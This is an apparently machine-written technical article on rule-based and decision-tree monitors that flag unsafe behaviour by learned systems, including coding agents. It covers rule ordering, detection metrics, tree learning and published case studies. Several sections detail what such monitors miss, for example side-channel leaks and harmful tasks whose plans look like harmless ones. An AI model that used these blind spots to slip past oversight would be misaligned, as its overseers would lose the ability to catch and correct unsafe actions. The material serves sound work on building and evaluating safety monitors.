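# Rule-based and decision-tree monitors for learned AI systems, and the unsafe behaviour they miss

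## What a rule-based monitor is and how it is judged

A rule-based monitor is a program that observes another program and flags behaviour that meets human-readable conditions. The observed program is a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Examples include a neural network that steers a robot and a language-model agent, which is a model trained on text that can also run commands or edit files on a computer. A monitor for such an agent might raise an alarm whenever the agent deletes files and accesses folders outside the project in the same run.

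Engineers accept learned systems in dangerous settings because some functions are impossible to program by hand (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023, *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*). Developers teach such a system by example rather than from a specification, so nobody can state exactly where its competence ends. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why checks before release are often not enough. The remedy it surveys is a separate component that checks for violations of specific safety properties and triggers a corrective action. The survey names simplicity as a key trait of this component, which has to be more dependable than the system it watches. For a mobile robot, the objective "do not collide with a human" can be reduced to comparing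 the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser senses. This requires no knowledge of how the network chose the robot's path.

### During the run or after it

A runtime monitor checks behaviour as it happens and can therefore interrupt it. An audit monitor works afterwards on a trace, which is the recorded sequence of states, actions and results from one run. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) calls these online and offline monitoring and describes the trade-off between them. Online monitoring always slows the system somewhat, because extra code runs alongside it. Offline monitoring interferes only by logging events, but it gives its verdict after the run is over.

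Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, built a runtime monitor for agents. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response. For example, one rule is triggered when an agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient is not a verified family member, the agent must wait until the user confirms. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a checker for auditing recorded runs. It goes through each run once and applies eight rules, including rules on the order of steps and on amounts.

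A monitor can detect some kinds of misbehaviour during a run and others only at the end. *AgentSpy* (2026) presents a rule-based observer that works from system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. One system call is enough to prove that an agent has broken a prohibition, for example by reading a private key. But a monitor has to wait until the end of the run to judge whether the agent met an obligation, such as following the developers' guidance for a task.

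### Predicates, rules and the default verdict

The smallest part of a monitor is the predicate, a yes-or-no test on a trace or on one event in it, such as "the command deletes files". A rule combines predicates and fires, giving a verdict, exactly when all of them hold. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) represents a rule as a pair (L, o), where L is a list of conditions joined by "and" and o is the outcome.

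Engineers can arrange rules in several ways. The simplest is a rule set, which flags a case when any one of its rules fires. Here is a small one for a coding agent, an agent that writes and runs software:

- Rule A: IF the run deletes files AND the run touches folders outside the project, THEN unsafe.
- Rule B: IF the run reads a credentials file (one that holds passwords or access keys) AND the run sends data to an outside address, THEN unsafe.
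- Otherwise: safe.

The last line is the default verdict, which a case receives when no rule matches it. The textbook chapter *Decision Rules* calls a collection of rules exhaustive when it covers every possible case, and notes that adding a default makes any collection exhaustive. Exhaustiveness guarantees only that every run gets a verdict, and an unsafe run that matches neither rule gets the verdict "safe".

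The same monitor can take the form of an ordered rule list, in which the first matching rule decides and the program ignores the rest:

- IF the conditions of Rule A hold, THEN unsafe;
- ELSE IF the conditions of Rule B hold, THEN unsafe;
- ELSE safe.

The order of these two rules doesn't matter, because both lead to the same verdict, but order matters once rules disagree. Suppose an engineer adds the rule "IF the user approved every command, THEN safe". The new rule overrides both A and B if it comes first, but has no effect if it comes last, because any run that matches neither A nor B is judged "safe" anyway.

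Products check their rules in different orders. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code checks "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first match. Docker's software for running agents checks "deny", then "allow", then "ask". A command that matches both an "ask" rule and an "allow" rule therefore stops for the user's approval in Claude Code but runs without approval in Docker's system. When two rules in an unordered set fire with different verdicts, which Siala and colleagues call negative overlap, the designer has to supply a tie-breaking method. A monitor whose rules all yield "unsafe" avoids this problem.

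The third form is a decision tree, a sequence of branching tests that sends every case to exactly one leaf, where the verdict stands:

```
Does the run delete files?
  yes: Does it touch folders outside the project?
         yes: UNSAFE
         no:  Does it read a credentials file?
                yes: Does it send data to an outside address?
                       yes: UNSAFE
                       no:  safe
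                no:  safe
  no:  Does it read a credentials file?
         yes: Does it send data to an outside address?
                yes: UNSAFE
                no:  safe
         no:  safe
```

The tree gives the same verdict as the rule set on every run, but it is longer. It repeats the two questions about credentials because a run can reach them by two routes, and it has seven leaves where the rule set has two rules. Siala and colleagues treat a tree as a special rule set in which each path from the first question to a leaf is one rule. Exactly one path matches any case, so rules cannot conflict and the default never applies. Four of the seven paths here end in "safe", so a reader can look up the conditions behind that verdict, which the rule set gives only by default. Having these conditions does not make the verdict any more likely to be right.

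Working monitors are larger. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) examines one with 174 rules. Each rule is a regular expression (a pattern that text either matches or does not) applied to the text of the action that an agent proposes. The monitor's verdicts are allow, warn, block and review. The default verdict does not have to be "safe" either. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, if the rules and settings do not decide a call, it can go to a function that the developer supplies.

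### Why engineers choose rules

Many engineers instead use a second neural network as the monitor, usually a language model asked to judge what the agent did. Rules are faster and cheaper to run. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, puts a coded check at microseconds, and a model's judgment at seconds plus the fee for the text it processes. Wang and colleagues found that evaluating the predicates for a code-running agent took 2.83 milliseconds on average, while the agent's runs averaged 25.4 seconds. Rules are also deterministic. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which turns rules for assessing company founders into program code, stresses that the same rule returns the same output on every run, whereas a model can answer the same question differently each time. When a rule gives an odd result, an engineer can open the code, change it and run it again. Advocates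 value this ability to inspect rules most, though how far it holds in practice is a separate question.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

To judge a monitor, an engineer needs cases already known to be safe or unsafe. People usually label these cases. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, had three annotators label each of 200 sampled cases and used the majority label.

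The running example is an invented log containing the traces of 1,000 runs of a coding agent. Reviewers have labelled 120 of the runs unsafe and 880 safe. Rules A and B together flag 116 runs.

| | Unsafe runs | Safe runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 72 | 44 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 48 | 836 | 884 |
| All runs | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe runs that the monitor flags, here 72 of 120, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are unsafe, here 72 of 116, or 62%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe runs that the monitor flags, here 44 of 880, or 5%. The monitor's coverage gap is the 48 unsafe runs in the second row, which it missed either because no rule describes them or because the trace does not record what made them unsafe. Rule coverage is the share of all runs, safe or unsafe, that satisfy a rule's conditions, and is 11.6% for A and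 B together.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure here. The monitor judges 908 of 1,000 runs correctly, or 90.8%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would still score 88%. Ferreira and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead in this way wherever one class far outnumbers the other.

Precision also has a weakness, because it depends on how common unsafe runs are. If the agent improves, for example, only 120 runs in 10,000 might be unsafe, while recall stays at 60% and the false-positive rate at 5%. The monitor would then catch 72 unsafe runs and flag 494 of the 9,880 safe ones. Precision would fall from 62% to 13% even though the rules had not changed, and about seven in eight alarms would be false.

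The false-positive rate depends on which safe runs the engineer tests. The eight rules in *trajectory-judge* caught two thirds of the faults and raised no false alarms on clean runs. A further rule, which required certain steps to occur in sequence, caught all 50 faults in which the agent had used the wrong tool, also with no false alarms on clean runs. However, the same rule flagged 27 of 47 agent episodes that the original checker had passed. Some of those flags may have been correct, but a false-positive rate of zero on one set of clean runs is weak evidence about the rate on another.

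### From verdicts to harm and lost work

All these figures treat one missed run as equal to any other, and none of them records what happened after the alarm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for the system as a whole. They give each situation a safety score and a mission score, the second for how much useful work the system gets done, and average both over the situations that the system is likely to meet. Write S for the average safety score and M for the average mission score:

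- Safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it
- Residual hazard = S of a system that never errs − S with the monitor
- Availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and residual hazard is the hazard that remains. Together they equal the total hazard of the unmonitored system.

If each run scores either 0 or 1, the system-level measures are the earlier ones multiplied by the share of unsafe or safe runs. Suppose a run in the log scores 0 for safety if it is unsafe and the monitor does not flag it, and 1 otherwise. The average is 0.880 without the monitor and 0.952 with it, and a perfect agent would score 1. The safety gain is therefore 0.072 and the residual hazard 0.048. Dividing these by the share of unsafe runs, 0.12, gives the recall of 60% and the miss rate of 40%. If a run scores 0 for its mission when it is safe and the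 monitor flags it, and 1 otherwise, the availability cost is 0.044. Dividing this by the share of safe runs, 0.88, gives the false-positive rate of 5%.

That scoring assumes that all unsafe runs do equal harm and that every alarm prevents the harm in full, and neither is likely. If each of the 48 missed runs did ten times the damage of a flagged one, the monitor would prevent 72 units of harm out of 552, or 13%, though its recall would still be 60%. An audit monitor prevents no harm in the run it flags, so any safety gain must come from what people repair afterwards.

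Guerin and colleagues used a driving simulator to test how much the choice of scoring matters. A pedestrian stepped out between parked cars, a neural network looked for pedestrians in the camera image, and a monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detections appeared and vanished implausibly. The team ran 53 simulations with various image faults. The monitor did well when scored on spotting the network's errors, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 (a recall of about 76%) and an availability cost of only 0.065. When scored on accidents, it prevented half of the collisions, which occurred in 15% of the scenarios without it, but it cut the car's running time by 80%. Part of that loss arose because the first alarm ended the drive for good, and a car that could start again would lose less. But a single false alarm early in a run can still eliminate the rest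 of the drive, and counting the monitor's verdicts does not measure that loss.

False alarms can also reduce safety. In the same study, a drone in an emergency picked a landing place from a camera image, and a monitor could reject candidate places. Rejecting a good place sometimes left only worse ones, so the safety gain was negative on some images.

Wang and colleagues measured how their rules affected both hazardous and safe tasks, using a language-model agent that controls a robotic arm. Without the rules, the agent carried out hazardous tasks in nine of the ten hazard categories tested, including 78.57% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. With the rules, it carried out none. However, the team had written the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks, so the result shows how well the rules fit hazards the team already knew about. The share of safe tasks that the agent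 completed also fell with the rules, from 58.62% to 54.26%, a relative drop of about 7%.

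## How rules and decision trees are learned from labelled behaviour

Engineers who write rules by hand can cover only the hazards they have thought of. A learning algorithm can instead derive rules from runs that people have labelled. The engineer prepares a table with one row for each run, one column for each predicate and a final column for the label. The algorithm then chooses which predicates to combine, either by growing a decision tree from the top down or by finding rules one at a time. People still have to supply the predicates and the labels.

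### Growing a tree

A tree-growing algorithm starts with all the runs in one group and looks for the test that best separates the unsafe runs from the safe ones. To compare tests it needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common choice is the Gini impurity, which is the chance that two runs drawn at random from the group have different labels (the same run may come up twice). If a share p of the group is unsafe, then:

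Gini impurity = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

The impurity is 0 when all runs have the same label and 0.5 when half are unsafe. In the example log of 1,000 runs, 120 are unsafe, so p is 0.12 and the impurity is 0.211.

The algorithm now tries every predicate in the table. Suppose one of them is "the run uses a command that needs administrator rights", and it holds for 100 runs, 80 of them unsafe.

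| Group | Runs | Unsafe | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 1,000 | 120 | 0.211 |
| Uses administrator rights | 100 | 80 | 0.320 |
| Does not | 900 | 40 | 0.085 |

The test's score is the average impurity of the two new groups, weighted by their size, which is 0.1 × 0.320 + 0.9 × 0.085, or about 0.108. This is roughly half the impurity of the whole log. The group of 100 is more mixed than the whole log, but it is small, and the other 900 runs are much less mixed. A weaker test might be "the run lasts more than 50 steps". If 300 runs pass it and 60 of those are unsafe, the weighted impurity falls only to 0.206. The algorithm picks the test with the lowest score. For measurements such as a distance or a number of steps, it creates predicates by sorting the values and trying a cut-off between each pair of neighbouring values.

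The learning algorithm then repeats the search within each group. Among the 100 runs with administrator commands, the best test might be whether the user approved the command. Suppose 80 of these runs lacked approval and 76 of those 80 were unsafe. The path from the top of the tree to the leaf for these 80 runs gives a rule: IF the run uses a command that needs administrator rights AND the user did not approve it, THEN unsafe. On the log, the rule has 95% precision (76 of 80) and 63% recall (76 of 120). The other 20 runs in the branch, 4 of them unsafe, go to a leaf labelled "safe" because most of them were safe. The tree therefore misses the 4 unsafe runs unless a further test can separate them.

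A branch stops growing when all its runs have the same label or when no test lowers the impurity. If there are many predicates, this may not happen until nearly every run has its own leaf. Such a tree overfits, meaning that it matches the log closely but will do badly on new runs. Engineers therefore set limits, such as a maximum depth or a minimum number of runs per leaf. They can also prune the tree, for example by letting it grow large and then replacing a subtree with a single leaf wherever the subtree does not reduce the number of errors on data held back from training.

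These limits can make the tree miss unsafe behaviour that is rare. If the agent disabled a backup in only 3 runs of the log, a minimum of 5 runs per leaf would prevent the tree from isolating them. Pruning can also remove branches that catch unsafe runs. Suppose that, among the 900 runs without administrator commands, a subtree would catch 10 of the 40 unsafe runs and wrongly flag 12 safe ones. A single leaf labelled "safe" makes 40 errors and the subtree makes 42 (30 missed runs and 12 false alarms), so pruning removes the subtree. If the engineer counts a missed run as five errors, the totals become 200 and 162, and the subtree stays. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, also gave missed cases more weight when they trained monitors for a taxiing aircraft. The resulting trees raised more false alarms but missed fewer dangerous situations.

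The method greedily picks the best test for the next step without looking further ahead, so it can miss tests that are useful only in combination. Suppose an agent can change either a live server or a test server, and a run is unsafe whenever the agent changes the server the user didn't name. If users name each server equally often, "the agent changed the live server" holds for half of the unsafe runs and half of the safe ones, and so does "the user named the live server". Neither test alone lowers the impurity, but together they would separate all the unsafe runs from the safe ones. An engineer who suspects this can add a predicate that compares the changed server with the named one. Other algorithms search for the best tree as a whole, which is the approach Torfah and colleagues used, or improve a whole rule set by stochastic search.

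### Learning one rule at a time

Separate-and-conquer learning builds a set of rules without building a tree first. On the example log it would go as follows:

1. Start with a rule that has no conditions and flags everything. It covers 1,000 runs with a precision of 12%.
2. Add the condition that improves the rule most. Here this is the use of administrator rights, which leaves 100 runs and raises the precision to 80%.
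3. Add further conditions while they help. Requiring that the user did not approve the command leaves 80 runs, with a precision of 95%.
4. Keep the rule and remove all 80 runs that it covers from the training data, including the 4 safe ones.
5. Search for the next rule among the other 920 runs, of which 44 are unsafe. Stop when no unsafe runs remain or no acceptable rule can be found.

Every path in a tree begins with the same test, which is why the tree for Rules A and B repeated its credential tests on several branches. Here the second rule can begin with any predicate, so the learner doesn't have to repeat a group of conditions in this way.

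The learned rule depends heavily on how the learner measures improvement. *ROC 'n' Rule Learning* shows that most of the usual scores, including the Gini index, are equivalent to either precision or a weighted difference, which is the number of unsafe runs covered minus the number of safe runs covered times a weight. These two kinds of score can rank the same rules in opposite orders. A rule that covers just 3 runs, all unsafe, has a precision of 100%, compared with 80% for the administrator test. On the weighted difference with a weight of 1, the administrator test scores higher, 60 to 3. With a weight of 5, its score drops to −20 and the smaller rule ranks higher again. An engineer who wants high recall should be wary of a learner that scores by precision alone, since it may produce many tiny rules that fit the log but little other data.

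*Rule Learning Algorithms*, the documentation for the rule-learning library MLRL-BOOMER, notes that the procedure produces an ordered list of rules. The order matters because the algorithm learns each later rule only from the cases that earlier rules left over, so a later rule may not hold for the data as a whole.

PART, introduced in *Generating accurate rule sets without global optimization* (Frank and Witten, 1998), combines this procedure with tree growing. To find a rule, it grows a pruned tree on the remaining data, turns the leaf that covers the most cases into a rule, and discards the rest of the tree. It then removes the covered cases and repeats. Because it needs only one leaf, it doesn't have to finish the tree. It expands the purest branches first and stops when it reaches a subtree that pruning would not simplify. On standard datasets, Frank and Witten found that PART's rules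 were as accurate as those of C4.5, which derives rules from a full tree, and more accurate than those of RIPPER, which learns them one by one. In the machine-learning toolkit Weka, PART requires only two cases in a leaf by default. Two cases are weak evidence for a safety rule, so an engineer should check how many support each rule.

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, used PART to describe when neural networks misjudge images of people sitting in a car. The predicates referred to the settings of the simulator that drew the images, such as the angle of the head, rather than to pixels. For each image on which the network failed, a search also looked for a very similar image on which it succeeded, so that PART could place the boundary between them precisely. One of the resulting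 lists was, in effect:

1. IF the head turns more than 50.34 degrees, THEN failure;
2. ELSE IF it turns less than 13.34 degrees, THEN correct;
3. ELSE IF it tilts more than 60 degrees and turns more than 30, THEN failure;
4. ELSE IF it tilts 60 degrees or less, THEN correct;
5. ELSE failure.

The fourth rule would be wrong outside the list, because it would predict a correct answer for an upright head turned by 55 degrees, which the first rule classifies as a failure. The list is also longer than necessary. Between 13.34 and 50.34 degrees, rules 3 and 5 together flag every head tilted by more than 60 degrees, so the 30-degree threshold in rule 3 does not change any of the list's outputs. It would be a mistake to read that threshold as a fact about the network.

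### Trees fitted to recorded failures

A decision tree needs many examples of failure to learn from, but a well-trained system rarely fails. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) addressed this with STARLA, a tool that searches for failures in agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). They tested it on two small benchmark agents. One balances a pole on a moving cart, and an episode (a single run) is faulty if the cart leaves its track. The other drives an underpowered car out of a valley and must not cross the left-hand border.

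STARLA starts with random runs of the agent and uses a genetic algorithm to create new episodes from them. It may join the start of one episode to the end of another, at a point where the agent's estimated rewards for its possible actions are similar. Or it may slightly alter one state, such as the angle of the pole, and let the agent continue from there. The search favours episodes that earn little reward, that a classifier rates as likely to fail, or in which the agent was close to choosing a different action. After at most ten generations, STARLA replays the candidates in the simulator and keeps those that fail. When limited to 5,441 executed episodes, it found 2,367 faulty cart episodes on average, compared with 1,789 for random testing.

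The team then trained decision trees on equal numbers of faulty episodes from the search and safe episodes from random runs. Each predicate tested whether an episode passed through an abstract state, which is a group of situations that the agent values alike. One rule flagged any cart episode that passed through two of these states and never through a third. In the first two, the cart was near the right end of the track and the pole leaned hard to the right, so the agent could save the pole only by driving off the end. In the third, the cart still had room to recover. In cross-validation, which tests each tree on data left out of its training, the rules for the cart had a median precision of 98.75% and a median recall of 98.90%. For the car, the medians were 96.25% and 93%.

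The precision would be lower where failures are rare, because half the episodes in these data were faulty. The cart figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1.3%, which would give a precision of about 44% if only 1% of episodes were faulty. Random testing found faults in about a third of the cart episodes, but Zolfagharian and colleagues expect far fewer faults in real-world agents. The design may also have made the task easier. All the faulty episodes came from the search and all the safe ones from random runs, so a tree could gain accuracy by separating the two sources. Episodes bred from the same parents also share long stretches, so near copies may have ended up in both the training and the test data.

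Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, used trees to improve the agent as well as to describe it. They labelled individual actions as desirable or undesirable, trained a tree on the labels, and then retrained the agent, reducing its reward whenever the tree classed an action as undesirable. They did this for Aurora, an agent that controls how fast a computer sends data over a network, and for agents that control traffic lights and play the video game Snake.

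| Agent | Labelled actions: undesirable / desirable | Depth of tree | Accuracy of tree | Fall in share of undesirable actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 11,000 / 11,000 | 9 | over 99.5% | about 60% |
| Traffic lights | 14,000 / 82,000 | 10 | over 99% | 89.4% |
| Snake | 3,500 / 18,000 | 8 | 99.92% | 93% |

For the traffic lights and Snake, accuracy is the average of the rates for the two classes, so the larger class does not dominate it. The retrained agents earned more reward than the originals in the first two cases and about 1.5% less in Snake. In Snake, the dominant predicates compared two items, for example whether the snake's current direction matched the chosen action. A greedy algorithm that tests each item separately might not find such a relation.

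The near-perfect accuracy is less impressive than it looks because simple criteria determined the labels in the experiments. Aurora's action was labelled undesirable if it lowered the sending rate even though delays were very low and the ratio of sent to received packets had been below 1.2 in all of the last ten readings. The tree learned thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2. Carmel and Katz intended the method for cases in which an expert can recognise bad behaviour but cannot write down a formula for it. The experiments show that a tree can recover a short rule from examples, and that an agent can learn from the tree's classifications, but they leave open how well a tree would reproduce such an expert's judgements.

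### Labelling a step by what followed

Carmel and Katz could label each action separately because a wrong turn in Snake is wrong as soon as it is made, but many dangers become apparent only later. For example, a coding agent might read a credentials file at step 3 and send the contents to an outside address at step 9. The reviewers of the example log labelled whole runs, which is enough to train an audit monitor. A runtime monitor has to judge a run in progress, so its training data need a label for each earlier step, based on what happened afterwards.

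In the method that Torfah and colleagues describe, the engineer cuts each recorded run into overlapping windows of fixed length. The engineer then labels a window "unsafe" if the system violates its specification within a set number of steps after the window ends, called the prediction horizon, and "safe" otherwise. Suppose that windows are 5 steps long, the horizon is 10 steps, and a violation occurs at step 25. The ten windows that end at steps 15 to 24 are labelled "unsafe", while the ten that end at steps 5 to 14 are labelled "safe", although they come from the same run.

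The horizon should match the time a fallback needs. An alarm half a second before a collision is useless if the car takes a second to stop. But with a very long horizon, many windows are labelled "unsafe" when nothing in them yet points to danger, and the learning algorithm will fit the tree to noise.

Identical windows can also have different labels, because two runs may look the same for a while and then diverge. No test on the window can separate them, so they end up in the same leaf. Torfah and colleagues mention two remedies. The cautious remedy is to label every copy "unsafe" if any of them led to a violation. The other is to average the labels when they are numbers that measure how far the system was from a violation. If a window occurs 1,000 times and a violation follows once, the cautious remedy creates 999 false alarms in the training data alone. With yes-or-no labels, averaging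 would give a risk of 0.1%, and the engineer would have to decide whether that justifies an alarm.

Torfah and colleagues ran 500 simulations of a plane moving along a runway. It steered using a neural network, which used camera images to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline. The specification required the plane to get within 2.5 metres of the line and stay there. To ignore brief lapses, the team labelled a window "safe" if the specification held in at least 8 of the 10 steps that followed a 5-step horizon. Their first tree used only the weather, the time of day and the plane's starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the plane's shadow caused errors in the network's estimates. Even with this monitor, the plane often left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where skid marks covered the centreline. The team added the skid marks to the data and lengthened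 the window from 1 step to 10. The new tree called for manual control after the plane had driven over skid marks for 10 steps. The team illustrates these results with example runs but gives no recall or false-positive rate.

### Predicting collisions in a driving simulator

The bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) does report rates for a monitor that had to predict whether a moving car would hit a parked one. The monitor's input was 5 time steps of data: readings from two distance sensors, the steering angle, and the speed at which each sensor was approaching the parked car. The prediction horizon was 10 steps, or one second. When the monitor raised an alarm, the car braked. The car followed a simple lane-keeping program, not a neural network, so the study is evidence about learning trees from later outcomes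 but only indirect evidence about monitoring a learned system.

Some labels were wrong at first because colliding cars in the simulator passed straight through each other. Some windows in which the cars overlapped counted as safe, since the cars had separated again ten steps later. Cluitmans fixed this by making the car stop on contact.

Training ran for 50 rounds. In each round the simulator produced 2,000 new runs with the current monitor switched on, and Cluitmans added the windows that the monitor had misjudged to the training data and trained a new tree. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* had earlier investigated this use of counterexamples. There were three scenarios:

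| Scenario | Collisions without monitor | Collisions with final monitor | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: a "same lane" predicate decides the outcome | 27.40% | 0.00% | 27.40% |
| II: no such predicate; cars start in random lanes | 38.40% | 2.50% | 40.15% |
| III: car pulls out from behind the parked car | 35.48% | 5.40% | 74.13% |

The first scenario checked whether the method works at all, and the tree needed only one test. In the second, the monitor prevented most collisions with few unnecessary stops. The third result was poor. Only 35.48% of the runs would have ended in a collision, so at least 38.65% of all runs triggered an alarm without an impending collision, a false-positive rate of at least about 60%. The figures may overstate the monitor's performance, because Cluitmans calculated them on the runs used to train the first monitor.

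These false-positive figures are inferred, because Cluitmans could not count false alarms directly. Once an alarm has stopped the car, nobody can observe whether it would have crashed. Replaying the run without the monitor did not help, because the simulator's random choices came out differently. Any runtime monitor that intervenes has this problem, and later training data from the same system will lack the outcomes that would show whether its alarms were right.

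The final tree for the third scenario had 415 nodes, up from 213 in the first tree for that scenario, and Cluitmans concludes that it overfitted. This may be partly because each test in such a tree uses only one measurement. The danger depends on distance and speed together, so a 10-metre gap that is ample at walking pace is too short at motorway speed. The tree can only approximate the sloping boundary between safe and dangerous combinations with a series of steps, each of which needs its own tests and data. Cluitmans suggests trying tests that combine several measurements, which take more computation and can also overfit, or other classifiers such as neural networks.

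### Learning a model of the system instead

In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) use a different method to turn windows into alarms. They first learn a model of how the monitored system behaves, then use it to calculate the risk. In this hidden Markov model, the system moves between states with certain probabilities, and the monitor receives only noisy signs of the current state. Since the probabilities are estimated from limited data, the model stores a range for each one, which narrows as more data arrive. The monitor identifies which states are compatible with its observations and reports the highest risk of a violation that the ranges allow. When data are scarce, the ranges are wide, so the monitor tends to raise a false alarm rather than miss a danger.

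Skurka and colleagues tested this on simulated benchmarks, including a plane approaching a runway with vehicles on it and a game of snakes and ladders. They compared each monitor with an ideal one, which makes the best possible estimate from the available observations. Their monitor missed fewer dangers than the ideal one at every alarm threshold, except in a version of snakes and ladders that withheld some state variables from the learner. Its false-positive rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's. Monitors trained on data alone, with no model of the system, were clearly less accurate.

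We can't conclude much about decision trees from that last finding, because neither of the data-only monitors was a tree. One was a linear regressor, which multiplies each observation by a weight and adds up the results. The other was a neural network combined with conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching error bounds to predictions. Skurka and colleagues attribute the neural network monitor's weak results to its design, which assumes a system without randomness. A tree might have done better than the regressor, because it can represent thresholds and combinations of conditions that a linear formula cannot, but it might also have overfitted, as Cluitmans's tree did.

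The comparison was also uneven because the model-based learner received a list of the system's states and the possible moves between them, which the data-only methods did not have. On the largest benchmarks, with more than 10,000 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal. Calculating a risk is also slower with a model. On one benchmark it took 20 milliseconds, compared with 0.003 milliseconds for the regressor, though Skurka and colleagues had not tried to optimise the speed. The need to list the states in advance is probably the greater obstacle. It is manageable for vehicles on a runway, but it is hard to see what the list would contain for an agent that can run any command on a computer.

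## What the rules can refer to, and how far they can be read

A rule, whether learned by an algorithm or written by hand, can combine only the predicates that people supply, so it cannot describe a danger that none of them registers. Engineers have built predicates from the actions a system takes, the conditions around it and the activity inside its neural network. Their choice determines what the monitor can catch and affects how easily a person can understand it.

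### Visible actions

In AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues based most of their predicates on what an agent is about to do. A rule can start when the agent has planned an action but not yet carried it out, when the surroundings change, or when the agent finishes its task. This rule is for an agent that controls a robotic arm:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
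end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Whenever the agent plans to pour a liquid, the program checks whether the target is something that may get wet, such as a houseplant, and stops the agent if it isn't. This rule prevented 96 hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop.

Another rule requires the user's approval before an agent runs Python code that contacts a website outside an approved list and also writes or prints something. Both checks examine the text of the code without following data through it, so the rule would fire on a program that downloads a page from an unlisted site and prints only the word "done". Wang and colleagues consider this good enough as a first safeguard and suggest that analysing data flow would make it more accurate.

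The team tested its code rules on 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. They flagged nothing in two categories, but the team found that the agent's code there did not contain the requested fault. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 attempts, or 91%. Of the 31 they missed, 22 were programs that could leak secrets through a side channel, such as their running time. Such a leak does not correspond to any particular command, which may be why the rules rarely caught it.

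Reviewers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, including all 24 flagged for unpacking stored data with a method that can execute code hidden in the data. The predicate detected the risky method, but the data in these programs was harmless.

A monitor can also check a whole plan before the agent carries out any of it, as the one in *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) does. For each step, the plan lists the tool, its arguments (the values the agent passes to it), the permissions it needs, its side effects and its cost. It also states whether the step is irreversible and whether it touches sensitive data. Nine fixed rules check for problems such as missing permissions, irreversible actions, network access and overspending. A separate program searches the arguments for passwords, sensitive file paths and suspicious web addresses.

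The arguments matter because "read a file" looks the same whether the file holds a shopping list or a password. On the team's synthetic test cases, searching the arguments raised the F1 score for detecting access to sensitive data from 0.273 to 1.000. F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 1 only when both are perfect.

Some dangers appear only over several exchanges, and Hossain and colleagues wrote 120 sessions to test whether their monitor could catch them. When the monitor judged each plan separately, it caught none of the 95 dangerous plans. When it also kept a record of exposed data, accumulated permissions, repeated unsafe attempts and total cost, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in the 25 harmless sessions. Because the team wrote both the sessions and the features that catch them, the perfect score probably overstates how well the monitor would do on real sessions.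 The failure without a record is still informative, because no rule about a single plan can express a danger that depends on an earlier one.

Hossain and colleagues conclude that inspecting plans works when the danger shows in tools, arguments, permissions or side effects. On R-Judge, a public collection of recorded agent runs, their monitor's precision and recall were both about 86%. It did much worse on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks that often use the same tools. An email tool, for example, can send either an invitation or a threat. The monitor's recall was 70.5%, but it also flagged about 68% of the harmless tasks, so its precision was only 50.8%, close to the 50% expected from flagging tasks at random.

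For this test, the team built each plan from the list of tools that a task needed and left out the user's request. The rules could not tell the pairs apart because the plans contained almost nothing that distinguished them. A monitor that could read the request or the full text of the email might separate many of the pairs.

### Surrounding conditions

When a neural network misinterprets a camera image, the resulting action often doesn't look suspicious. If a car's network fails to detect a vehicle ahead, the car drives on. An engineer can instead write predicates about the conditions in which such mistakes are likely. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) does this for a network that detects objects on the road, using predicates for the weather, scene type, time of day, and the image's brightness, contrast, clearness and blur.

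Their monitor uses fuzzy rules, whose conditions can hold to a degree instead of simply being true or false. The learning algorithm sorts the training images into groups with similar conditions and describes each group by a typical example, called a prototype. For a new image, it calculates how well the image fits each group:

Membership = 1 / (1 + d² / σ²)

Here d is the distance between the image's conditions and the prototype, and σ measures the group's spread. Membership is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of σ and 0.2 at 2σ. Each group has a rule that uses the conditions to predict whether the network will make a mistake.

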